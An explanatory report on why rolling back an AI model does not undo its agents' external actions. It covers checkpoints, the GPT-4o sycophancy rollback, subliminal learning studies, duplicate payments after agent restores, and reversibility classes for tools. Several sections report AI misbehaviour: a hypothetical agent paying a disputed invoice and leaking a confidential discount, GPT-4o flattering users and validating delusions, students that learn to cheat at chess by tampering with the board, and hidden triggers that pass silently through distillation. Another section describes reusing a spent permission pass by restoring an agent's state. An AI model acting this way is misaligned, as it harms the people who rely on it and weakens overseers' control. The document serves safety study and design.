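# Reversible models and irreversible actions in AI deployment

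## Models, agents and the argument from rollback

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from examples how to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers release new versions often and tend to keep the old ones. If a new version behaves badly, its developer can replace it with an earlier one, sometimes within hours. This safeguard, called model rollback, is much like a software firm's ability to withdraw a faulty update. But many models now also pay bills, write to customers, change files and steer machines, and replacing a model does not reverse a payment it has already made. The case for releasing a model that might have hidden faults therefore depends on being able to undo both the release and the model's actions.

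### Weights, checkpoints and deployment

Nearly all leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple, connected processing units loosely inspired by nerve cells. The strength of a connection is called its weight, and weights are learned in training rather than entered by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that when the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the strength of various connections so that the model does better. After a very large number of adjustments, the weights hold what the model has learned.

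Most of this happens in pre-training, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model by giving it further examples or by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and they alternate between these rounds and tests until the model does what they want. At any point, they can save the weights to disk as a very large file called a checkpoint. Loading last month's checkpoint restores last month's model without repeating the training.

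A model on its own is not yet a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model GPT-5 from the system ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Deployment is the step of making such a system available for use, inside the company or outside it. Outside users typically reach it through an app, or through a programming interface by which another company's software sends text to the model and receives the reply. Since the weights stay on servers that the developer controls, changing models is simple in principle: the developer points the servers at a different checkpoint, and the next request goes there. (Published weights are another matter, because the developer cannot reach the copies that other people have downloaded.)

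### How an agent acts

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as commands, payments, messages or machines. Most definitions also mention independence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI that makes plans, works through multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight".

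A program that produces text can pay a bill if other software acts on that text. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models. The programmer first describes the available tools to the model, including the inputs each one takes. The model's reply may then contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request has an identifier, the tool's name and its input. Ordinary software around the model reads the request, runs the operation and sends the result back as further text. The model continues from there, perhaps with one or more further calls, and the loop ends when a reply contains no tool calls.

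The model receives only a tool's description and the result of using it, not the code behind it. Whoever owns that code can therefore make a payment tool wait for approval, or refuse large sums, without changing the model's weights.

Anthropic runs the code for a few tools itself, such as web search, but it reports that the vast majority of tool use goes to tools that its customers define. For those tools, the customer's software carries out the operation. So the company that can withdraw the model is usually not the one that sent the payment, and it may have no way to reverse the payment.

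### An invoice, an email and a file

Suppose a furniture wholesaler lets an agent handle routine office work. On Monday morning the agent makes three tool calls. It pays a supplier's invoice for €4,800, emails a customer to say that her forty chairs will cost €85 each, and changes the price in the firm's shared price list from €110 to €85.

All three calls succeed, but they are all mistakes. The firm was disputing the invoice, and €85 was a discount it had promised to somebody else in confidence. On Tuesday the model's developer discovers that the new version tends to settle anything that looks unsettled, and withdraws it. By that afternoon, the wholesaler's requests are going to the previous checkpoint.

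The withdrawal replaced one file on the developer's own servers and left all three of Monday's changes in place. The supplier still has the €4,800, because the transfer is recorded in a bank's ledger and not in the model's weights. The customer still has the email and has read it, and the price list still shows €85. These are external effects, meaning changes outside the agent's own memory and workspace, in systems or people it does not control.

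*Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that revise their work while a task is still running, describes an agent's state at any time *t* as a pair (*E*ₜ, *W*ₜ). *E*ₜ is what the agent has read and concluded, and *W*ₜ is what its actions have changed in the world. Software can always roll back *E*ₜ by deleting text from the agent's working record, but it can roll back *W*ₜ only in part, depending on the action. The pair does not include the model's weights, so changing the checkpoint does not by itself alter *E*ₜ or *W*ₜ.

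Someone could still try to repair Monday's damage, though the three repairs would differ a good deal in difficulty. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) note in *Can You Undo It?* that a saved copy may bring back a private file, whereas deleting a public message does not make its readers forget it. But rolling back the model makes none of these repairs, and the wholesaler, the bank or the supplier has to carry out each one separately.

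### What misalignment means

The habit that the developer found on Tuesday is a case of misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims or follows dispositions that its developers and users did not intend. Definitions vary in wording. Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* instead defines it as behaviour or actions that are out of line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines the argument that misaligned agents would disempower humanity, finds a common core in goals or behaviours that are unintended or undesirable from a human point of view.

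Whether misalignment is a propensity or a behaviour makes a difference here. If it is a behaviour, then paying the disputed invoice was already a misalignment failure. If it is a propensity, the payment is only rather weak evidence of one, because the agent may have misread the invoice, a fraudster may have hidden an instruction in it, or a clerk may have forgotten to record the dispute. People can observe only behaviour, but a developer deciding whether to withdraw a model wants to know about the propensity, because it remains in the weights and affects how the model handles later invoices.

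A model can also acquire the bad habit without anyone wanting it to. Bengio and colleagues list two ways this can happen in their glossary, and either could explain the wholesaler's agent. In goal misspecification, developers set an objective that poorly represents what they intend. They might reward the model for clearing a queue of invoices, when the quickest way to clear it is to pay them. In goal misgeneralisation, the model learns a goal that fits its training data but applies it wrongly in new situations. Perhaps the firm owed the money on every invoice in training, so paying whatever arrived earned the same reward as paying only what was due.

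### The argument from rollback

Now consider a developer who has tested a model, has found nothing seriously wrong, and still cannot rule out misalignment. The developer might reason that release is acceptable anyway, because a mistake would be cheap to correct. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. If the model is misaligned, someone will notice.
2. A sound earlier model exists, and the developer can put it back.
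3. Putting it back stops further harm.
4. Someone can undo the harm already done, or that harm is small.

If all four hold, releasing a misaligned model leads to no more than a week of problems and some apologies, and the developer learns something that no laboratory test would have revealed.

OpenAI's post comes close to the first three premises, though it does not state the argument in this form. OpenAI defends what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps, learning from their use, and applying the lessons to the next model. It also wants humans to remain able to "intervene and deactivate capabilities as needed". But it does not claim that all harm is repairable. Its list of possible consequences includes an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving", and it foresees confining some future models to restricted environments or trusted users.

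Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the post soon after it appeared, arguing that it subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Whether or not this is fair to OpenAI, the argument from rollback does favour release, because if errors are easy to reverse, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to wait.

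Premises 1 to 3 concern the model: whether anyone notices the fault, whether a better version is available, and whether replacing the model stops the source of the trouble. Premise 4 concerns the world outside the model. A developer can make the first three premises very secure through monitoring and fast replacement without doing anything about the €4,800.

The argument also needs all four premises. Nobody may notice the habit, since a payment to a genuine supplier looks like any other payment. The earlier checkpoint may share the habit, because developers often update a model without repeating its pre-training, and a fault from that stage would be in both versions. The harm may continue without the model if the agent also set up a monthly standing order at the bank on Monday. It may even continue through the sound model, which opens the price list on Wednesday and quotes €85 to the next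 customer because nothing in the file marks the figure as wrong. Even if the first three premises hold, the supplier may refuse to return the money.

If each premise has a 90 per cent probability and the premises are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. These numbers are made up, and the premises are not in fact independent. Late discovery, in particular, leaves premise 1 true, because someone did eventually notice, but it increases the harm that premise 4 has to cover. Releasing the model may still have been right even if a premise fails, since the developer may have strong evidence that the model is safe or may expect benefits that outweigh the losses. The case for release then depends on that evidence or those benefits, and much less on the spare checkpoint.

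Whether a harm is "small" also depends on who bears it, and the party that judges it small enough to risk is often someone else. A loss of €4,800 is negligible for a large AI company but could mean a bad month for a wholesaler, and the customer who was emailed the wrong price never agreed to take part in a test.

### Three ways to secure the fourth premise

One can try to make premise 4 true in advance by changing what happens between the agent's request and its effect. There are broadly three ways to do this.

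Staging means carrying out an action on a copy, or in stages, before it takes full effect. The wholesaler's agent would edit a duplicate of the price list, and an employee would compare the two before the duplicate replaced the original.

Buffering means holding back a finished request so that someone can still cancel it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a design for software that runs agents under human supervision, buffers file changes by keeping each one in memory until the software confirms or discards it. The same design classes sending an email as irreversible, because the software cannot restore the earlier state on its own. An email still waiting in the outbox can be cancelled. A buffer is useful only before the commit, the moment when an effect leaves and can no longer be recalled automatically.

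Bounding means capping the size, number or reach of actions so that the owner knows the worst loss in advance. A limit of €1,000 a day on the agent's total payments would have blocked the disputed invoice and kept the firm's loss from any one day's payments to at most €1,000, whatever the model's aims turned out to be.

None of this requires a change to the weights, since it all happens in the software that receives the tool calls. It does require some idea of how long it takes to discover a fault. If the wholesaler had held its payments for an hour, the money would still have gone out on Monday, a day before the developer found anything. A two-day hold would have kept the €4,800 in the firm's account if somebody had gone through the queue when the news arrived on Tuesday, but it would also have made every supplier with an undisputed invoice wait two days.

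## What restoring an earlier model undoes

A developer who relies on rollback assumes that a sound earlier model exists (premise 2) and that restoring it stops further harm (premise 3). Switching the servers to another checkpoint is easy, but a model that has been running agents leaves behind unfinished conversations, stored notes and pending jobs, all of which the restored model may inherit.

### The steps of a rollback

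The developer first has to choose a checkpoint. The obvious choice is the version that was in service just before, because it has already been used by real users and is probably still compatible with the surrounding software. Instructions, tools and file formats may have changed along with the model, however, and running old software among newer parts can cause damage. In 2012, a rollback at the trading firm Knight Capital made its losses worse.

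The company then has to move user traffic to the earlier model. Each server must load the earlier weights first, and a company with many servers will usually switch them in batches to keep the service running. Both versions may be in use for some hours.

Sessions already under way are harder to handle. A model's weights do not change during a conversation, so the surrounding software supplies the earlier messages again at each turn. A restored model that takes over halfway therefore reads everything the withdrawn model wrote. Suppose the wholesaler's agent has processed twelve of thirty invoices when the switch happens. The restored model receives a record in which the agent paid all twelve without question, including disputed ones, and it may well treat this as the firm's practice. If the withdrawn model finishes the batch instead, a model the developer no longer trusts handles the other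 eighteen invoices. Ending the session avoids both problems, but then somebody has to find out which twelve invoices the agent paid.

Many agents also keep information from one session to the next. This includes memories, lists of open tasks, permissions, login credentials and the conditions that trigger an agent to act unprompted (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, *Always-On Agents*, 2026). Ding and colleagues warn that an agent can repeat a procedure from one successful job where it no longer fits. If Monday's version stored the note "pay this supplier on receipt", the restored model will still find it on Wednesday. They coded 435 works on such agents and found much more research on accumulating and retrieving this information than on repairing it, and they call rollback "the rarest capability".

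Queued jobs may run without a model. If the agent scheduled forty payment reminders for Thursday, an ordinary timer will send them no matter which checkpoint is in service. The wholesaler has to pause the queue and pick out the jobs that the withdrawn version created, which is much easier if each job is labeled with the model version that created it.

The developer can choose the checkpoint and redirect the traffic on its own. But customers who run the agents in their own software usually control the sessions, notes and queues, so the developer needs their help to ensure that premise 3 holds. At a minimum, it has to tell them quickly that it has withdrawn the model and what the fault was.

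### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched user feedback and internal signals over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation, to reduce the effect. On Monday 28 April it began a full return to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Some users therefore had the update for about five days.

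Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's prepared test sets and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it and on the whole seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the favourable results, despite the testers' vague unease, and later called that decision wrong.

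The cause also explains why the A/B test was a poor safeguard. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. People often like being agreed with, at least at first, so the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of approval that had helped produce the fault.

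The episode supports the rollback argument fairly well as far as the model itself is concerned. People noticed the fault within days, and OpenAI had an earlier version it could restore. The prompt change also reduced the problem somewhat before OpenAI changed the weights.

The rollback did much less for people who had already taken the model's advice. OpenAI acknowledged that the updated model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes support for delusions. Someone who asked on Saturday whether to quit a job and got an enthusiastic yes may have resigned before the rollback began. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions contacting such users or marking the affected replies, or estimates how many people acted on them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so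 if even one in 10,000 did, that would be 50,000 people. Somewhat similarly, many of the computers that crashed after a faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 still needed repair after the company had withdrawn it.

If a user reopened a conversation from that weekend, the restored model would also have received the sycophantic replies as input. This may not have mattered much in most chats, but it is the same problem as the wholesaler's half-finished batch.

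### Copies beyond recall

OpenAI could replace GPT-4o in ChatGPT because it controlled the servers. A developer that publishes a model's weights can later post a corrected version and a warning, and stop offering the faulty file. But everyone who has downloaded the file decides whether to replace it. Some will do so promptly, particularly companies that host the model for others, and some will never hear of the problem. People may also have trained the weights further and passed on the result under another name.

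From the day a developer releases a model's weights, it can no longer roll that model back for everyone, and this affects some of the strongest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the best closed model 3.3 per cent ahead of the best open one in March 2026, on a leaderboard based on human votes, and four of the ten highest-rated models had open weights. Users can still keep an older version and return to it, which is an advantage of open weights, but this protects only the users who do so.

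Stolen weights are harder to withdraw, since a thief has no reason to cooperate. Even after a successful rollback, somebody could steal the withdrawn checkpoint. The developer could prevent this by deleting every copy, but investigators may need one to find out what went wrong.

### Faults with no clear beginning

Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes a fault only if that checkpoint lacks it, which is doubtful in the case of GPT-4o. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, cites press reports of people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It argues that the April update made this pattern far worse but did not start it. The version OpenAI restored was better but may still have had the same fault.

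OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a harmless fault that built up gradually, as the company's models put more and more goblins into their metaphors. Many faults cause a sudden drop in a test score, which points to a particular change, but this one did not, and a single goblin in an answer looked charming. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of goblins rose by 175 per cent after the release of GPT-5.1. Early tests of GPT-5.5 still showed an odd preference for them.

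OpenAI traced much of the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose training had unintentionally given high rewards to metaphors with creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as everything else. The other third of the mentions came from ordinary responses, because a feedback loop in training had spread the habit beyond that personality. If the habit had been dangerous, it would have been unclear which checkpoint OpenAI should restore, because a 175 per cent rise in mentions implies that some occurred before GPT-5.1.

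With a reliable test for the fault, a developer can search its archive quickly. It tests the middle checkpoint, discards the half that cannot contain the fault's first appearance, and repeats, so an archive of 64 checkpoints needs about six tests. This assumes that the fault persisted once it appeared. Counting the word "goblin" is an unusually good test. A tendency to settle disputed invoices has no comparable word to count, and a disposition that appears only in rare circumstances is even harder to test for.

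The developer could instead restore a much older model than seems necessary. But that model will lack every repair made since, so the developer may replace a suspected fault with several known ones.

### Faults that pass to later models

A developer may use a model to train its successor before anyone suspects a fault. A common method is distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that filtering the teacher's outputs can fail to keep its faults out of the student, because a student can pick up a trait from data with no apparent connection to it. They named the effect subliminal learning.

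The basic experiment starts with two copies of the same model. The researchers give one copy, the teacher, a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. They then ask it to continue lists of numbers, discard any reply that contains anything but properly formatted numbers, and train the other copy, the student, on the rest. A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the trait. Although there is nothing about owls in the training numbers, the first student tends to name owls as its favourite animal more often than the control does.

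In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría of the University of Zurich repeated the animal experiment with 10,000 number lists per teacher and broadly confirmed its result. They also tested new traits. After learning from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump, a Qwen student named him in about 78 per cent of replies, compared with 0.06 per cent for the control. Inspecting the data would probably not have revealed such traits, because a simple classifier trained to separate one trait's number lists from ordinary ones scored only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

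However, some Qwen students became less likely to name the teacher's animal, and a third model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether students also pick up a tendency to cheat, which is closer to misalignment than a favourite animal or politician. Their models played chess against a program they could beat only by tampering with the game, for instance by overwriting the board position. The researchers altered a teacher's internal signals so that it cheated in nearly every game, then trained three students on 100,000 of its number lists. The students cheated in 58.3 per cent of games on average, compared with 10.9 per cent for the same model before this training. When the researchers had not steered the teacher towards cheating, its students cheated in at most 7.3 per cent of games.

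In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained teacher models to answer in French if a prompt contained a woman's name. Student models trained only on numbers answered in French to 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never to prompts with a man's name. This matters for rollback because a test can miss a fault like this if it doesn't include the trigger.

Dubiński and colleagues present these results as proof that such transfer is possible and make no claim about how often it happens in commercial training. The students never fully matched their teachers. In the chess experiment and the main French one, the students also learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next piece of text, which carry more information than the text alone.

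Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA saves computing resources by keeping a model's original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. The effect was strongest when this addition was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. In one setting, a student model's replies named wolves 50.4 per cent of the time under the prompt used in training, but only 12.9 per cent of the time with an empty prompt, close to its 8.9 per cent before training.

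The Zurich replication and all the *Beyond Owls* experiments used LoRA, so neither answers this objection. But Nief and colleagues could study only open-weight models, and Cloud and colleagues found their most consistent effects through OpenAI's training service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose. So it is unclear whether a large developer that trains all of a successor's weights needs to worry about this channel.

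The relation between the two models seems to matter more than the content of the data. When Dubiński and colleagues trained a model from a different family on a Qwen teacher's answers, it gained nothing from them. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise reports no transfer of animal preferences between Qwen and another model, OLMo, in either direction. So the risk is probably greatest when a developer makes the new version by post-training the same pre-trained model again, and lower when the developer starts again from pre-training. Some risk may remain even then, because *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* (2026) reports that social biases passed from a misaligned teacher to students in three other model families, through creative writing and code rather than number lists.

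A suspect model can also influence a successor by scoring its outputs, without writing any of its training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model wrote made-up syllables or numbers, and a judge model with a preference for one animal scored them. The scores alone moved the student's preference towards that animal in 17 of 48 experimental conditions. Developers use models as judges in training, so a record of who wrote the training data would not show this influence.

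Hidden signals may not be the main worry, because models now openly do much of the work of building their successors. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" at 26 per cent in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The figure does not mean that Claude determined 26 per cent of the next model's behaviour, but a faulty model that writes training code or selects examples has many chances to introduce mistakes that an overworked reviewer may miss.

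Suppose a developer withdraws version 7 because of a fault and discovers that it helped to build version 8. The developer has a reason to take version 8 out of sensitive work while it investigates, but the evidence does not show that version 8 has the fault, and discarding every model that version 7 helped to build would be very expensive. If the developer recorded which models wrote the data, scored the answers and changed the code, it can sometimes remove version 7's contribution and repeat only the affected training. Without those records, the last model it can trust may be version 6, and only if no earlier suspect model helped to build it.

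### Restoring an agent's memory can repeat its actions

Software that runs agents often saves an agent's working record at intervals so that the agent can return to an earlier point after an error. Programmers also call these copies checkpoints, but the copies contain text and program state rather than weights, so "saved state" is a less confusing name.

The wholesaler might want to restore its agent's saved state from Sunday night along with the earlier model, because this would remove every note that the faulty version wrote. But if the agent also paid a legitimate timber bill of €1,200 on Monday, Sunday's record still lists that bill as unpaid. The restored model, though working correctly, would pay it again. In the notation of *Revisable by Design*, the agent would have Sunday's *E* and Tuesday's *W*, and nothing in *E* would show that the two no longer match.

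Banks and other services have a standard protection against repeated requests. The sender attaches a unique reference to each payment, and the bank ignores any request whose reference it has already received. This works for conventional software, which sends the same request when it retries. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *ACRFence* why it fails for agents. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a reference and the payment goes through, but a faulty reply from another service then crashes the agent. The software restores the state from before the payment, and the agent writes the request again with a new reference. The bank treats it as a new payment and sends Bob another $500. Setting the model to always choose its most probable output does not solve this, because small rounding differences in the chips can still change the text.

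Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank. A duplicate payment occurred in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. The test was small and simulated, but the result fits what programmers have reported. In a survey of twelve widely used agent frameworks, they found complaints about repeated emails, charges and other tool calls, and no framework that guaranteed a call would take effect exactly once.

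Restoring an earlier version of an agent can also restore permissions it has already used. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data by issuing a single-use pass, and the agent deletes the data. A dishonest employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval. The agent has the pass again, with no record of having used it, and the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data. In simulation, both attempts to reuse a pass succeeded when the service checked only that the pass was genuine. Both failed when the service kept its own list of used passes, which restoring the agent could not alter.

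ACRFence, the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose, also depends on a record outside the agent. Software between the agent and its tools logs each irreversible call. After a restore, a second, smaller model compares any new call with the log. If the call amounts to the same action, the software returns the old receipt and sends nothing. If it differs in substance, for example because it names another recipient, the software blocks it until someone explicitly starts a separate line of work. The software also warns the agent about used passes. For the wholesaler, this would mean restoring Sunday's notes while keeping Monday's list of payments.

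Zheng and colleagues demonstrated the problem but did not build ACRFence. A later paper, *Resume Means Resume* (2026), formally specifies what should happen when an agent resumes, tests five frameworks against that specification, and provides a working repair.

The comparison of calls could still mistake a new payment for a repeat. ACRFence identifies a payment by its amount and recipient, and allows the reference to change between attempts. If the wholesaler has two separate bills of €1,200 from the same timber merchant, the second payment may look like a repeat of the first. The agent then receives the old receipt and marks the second bill as paid, though no money has been sent for it.

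## When an action can be undone

ACRFence's log of irreversible calls is only useful if somebody has already decided which calls are irreversible. A delete or undo command that seems to cancel an action doesn't necessarily make the action reversible, because the command may work perfectly and still leave people worse off than they were before the action.

### Restoration and compensation

In exact restoration, the affected state returns to what it was, and nobody outside has seen or acted on the change. Compensation is a second action that offsets the first without erasing it, such as a refund or a correction. An effect is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state, or compensate for the effect at an acceptable cost.

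Waghmare and Sufi set three requirements for exact restoration:

1. A full record of the prior state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
2. The principal, meaning the person or program whose powers are in question, can already write that state back without anyone else's help.
3. No outside party has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

An audit log that lists last week's prices meets the first requirement, but it doesn't give anyone permission to restore them. A firm can check the first two requirements before its agent acts, but the third depends on what other people do afterwards.

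*Revisable by Design* defines the same idea algebraically. An action *a* is reversible if it has an inverse *a*⁻¹ such that doing *a* and then *a*⁻¹ leaves the world unchanged. It is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can produce a state that is acceptable under the user's new instructions. Research on automated planning, as summarised in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), uses a slightly looser definition, in which an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. In the algebraic definition, *a*⁻¹ comes directly after *a*, but in an office several hours may pass and several colleagues may become involved before the action is undone.

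### Four hard cases

Suppose an agent posts a message on a firm's public page and deletes it a minute later, after one person has read it. The page looks as it did before, and the firm needed no one's permission to delete the post, but the third requirement fails because someone has read the post. Sending that reader a correction makes up for a wrong closing time, but not for disclosing a customer's medical details. Deleting the post is still worthwhile because it stops more people from reading it on the page. If nobody had read it, deleting it would have restored the earlier state exactly, but the firm could hardly prove that, since automated programs also copy public pages.

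A refund is the standard example of compensation. A shop's agent charges a customer €340 twice and refunds the second charge the next day. Her balance is correct again, though her statement shows the extra entries, and she will probably accept this. But if the second charge emptied her account and her rent payment failed, the refund does not cover the late fee or placate the landlord. As Waghmare and Sufi point out, having a refund command does not show that all the consequences are bounded.

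Suppose the agent sends a job offer to the wrong applicant, and the firm withdraws it the next morning. If she has not opened the email, a short apology will do. If she read it that evening and resigned from her job, the withdrawal does not give her the old job back, and the fairest remedy may be to honour the mistaken offer. The agent and the firm do the same things in both cases, but in the second the recovery window closed when she resigned, and the firm may not have known that she had.

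Suppose an agent garbles a paragraph of a shared contract at nine o'clock, a colleague rewrites a different paragraph at eleven, and the firm restores the eight o'clock copy at noon. This removes both the agent's mistake and the colleague's work. Comparing the restored contract with the eight o'clock copy won't reveal the lost work, because the two match.

### Five classes

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest how freely an agent may act in each.

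| Class | What it means | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The call meets all three requirements for exact restoration | Act alone and report it afterwards |
| R2, compensable | A second action can put things right to the principal's satisfaction, at a cost with a known limit | Ask first, unless the cost fits a budget agreed in advance |
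| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unbounded effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys something for good, or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate for | Never act alone |

A call with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and a call that the system does not recognise counts as R4. A system's owner can lower a call's class by arranging a backup before each call, unless the call discloses information.

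For the wholesaler's agent, reading an invoice is R0. Changing the price list is R1 if the firm kept the old figure and nobody outside the firm has seen the new one. The €4,800 payment is R3 at best, because the supplier has to agree to return the money.

The email to the customer is R4, but the taxonomies disagree about such emails. *Revisable by Design* lists a sent email as compensable, since the sender can follow it with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible. Neither rule suits every email, because a correction is adequate if the email gave a wrong delivery date but useless if it revealed a confidential discount. Waghmare and Sufi's rule also needs an awkward exception for incidental notifications. If an agent moves a calendar entry and the calendar automatically notifies the guests, they classify the action by whether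 the entry can be moved back. They acknowledge that the boundary between delivering a message and triggering a notification needs clearer guidance.

R2 has a different weakness, which is that the principal decides whether the remaining difference is acceptable, even when it affects someone else. In the double-charge example, the principal is the shop or its agent, but the customer has to deal with the angry landlord.

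### Labels for 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. An MCP server is a small program that offers one or more tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026). That study covers 177,000 MCP tools, so the 536 are a small selection.

They labelled 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. R4, the irreversible class, holds 21.5 per cent of all the tools and 57 per cent of the 203 that change anything. An agent with a similar set of tools could read a great deal safely, but more than half of the tools it could use to change something would do so irreversibly.

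Waghmare and Sufi drafted these labels with AI assistance, and their own check gives reason for caution. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His rating matched the draft for 75, was higher (less reversible) for 67 and was lower for six. For 139 of the ratings, he approved an AI model's proposals in batches, so the review was not independent.

The match rate of about half understates the agreement across the full list, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only about a tenth of the R0 tools, where agreement was high. Weighting each class by its actual size gives a match rate of roughly 74 per cent. The same weighting raises the irreversible share from 21.5 to about 31 per cent, but this higher share is uncertain because almost a fifth of it comes from three read-only tools that the review moved to R4.

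The review changed the restorable class, R1, the most. Of the 31 tools with a draft label of R1, it left one there and moved fifteen to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might observe a change and who could carry out the recovery. Depending on those assumptions, the class of exactly restorable tools is either small or almost empty. Labels at the irreversible end of the scale look much more stable, since the review sampled 34 tools with a draft label of R4 and kept 30 of them there.

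Toolmakers can use optional MCP hints to describe a tool, for instance as read-only or destructive. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their draft label in 118 cases. No hint indicates that a tool's effect can be compensated for, so all 13 comparable R2 tools were classed differently. The hints may be right in some of these cases, since the labels are only drafts. But a firm relying on the hints would have to check separately for refunds and cancellation fees.

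### Restoring the past can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery commands do what their users expect. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file, and in eight trials another person then edited it too. Restoring the whole earlier file erased the other person's work in all eight. Another method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, so it made no change in those trials. This preserved the later work but left the agent's mistake in the file.

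A third method, three-way merge, compares the original, the agent's version and the current file, and tries to remove only the agent's change. It succeeded in all four trials where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve, because no mechanical rule can determine which words the other person would have kept.

In Git, a program that records successive versions of a project, an agent saved a version and a contributor then saved another on top of it. The standard undo command steps back one version, so it removed the contributor's version from the branch and kept the agent's. The contributor's file was still on the disk and could be recovered, but only if somebody noticed that it was missing from the project's history.

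In SQLite, a widely used database program, the agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it. Deleting the table to undo its creation also deleted the row. The database then matched its original state, so a check that only compared "before" with "after" would have reported success. Similarly, deleting a new file exactly reverses its creation only if nobody else has put anything in it, though *Revisable by Design* treats creating and deleting files as exact inverses.

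The files were small and artificial, and Waghmare and Sufi chose the tests to probe particular claims, so the results do not show how often such losses happen in practice. But one counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that a matching state means a successful recovery.

One remedy is to state beforehand what the agent must not change. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built TaskVM, a prototype described in *Task-State Governance*, in which the user specifies what the agent should change and which facts must stay as they are. In their example, an agent moves a briefing by a day without changing a settled flight booking. If a colleague edits the same material in the meantime, the software shows the user a conflict instead of overwriting the edit. TaskVM protects a fact only if the user thought to list it and the software can check it on the screen.

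### One tool in five, one call in 125

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through the company's programming interface. About 8,000 of them, or 0.8 per cent, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

This does not contradict the 21.5 per cent, because Waghmare and Sufi counted tools and Anthropic counted uses of tools. Suppose an agent has five tools, and only the one that sends email is irreversible. If it makes 125 calls in a day and one sends an email, 20 per cent of its tools are irreversible but only 0.8 per cent of its calls are. The share of tools describes what the agent can do, while the share of calls describes only what it did that day. A misaligned agent, or one following a fraudster's instructions, might use the same five tools in very different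 proportions.

The 0.8 per cent of calls that were irreversible is a share of all calls, which must include many that only read something and so had nothing to undo. If nine calls in ten only read something (an invented figure), then 8 per cent of the calls that changed anything would have been irreversible.
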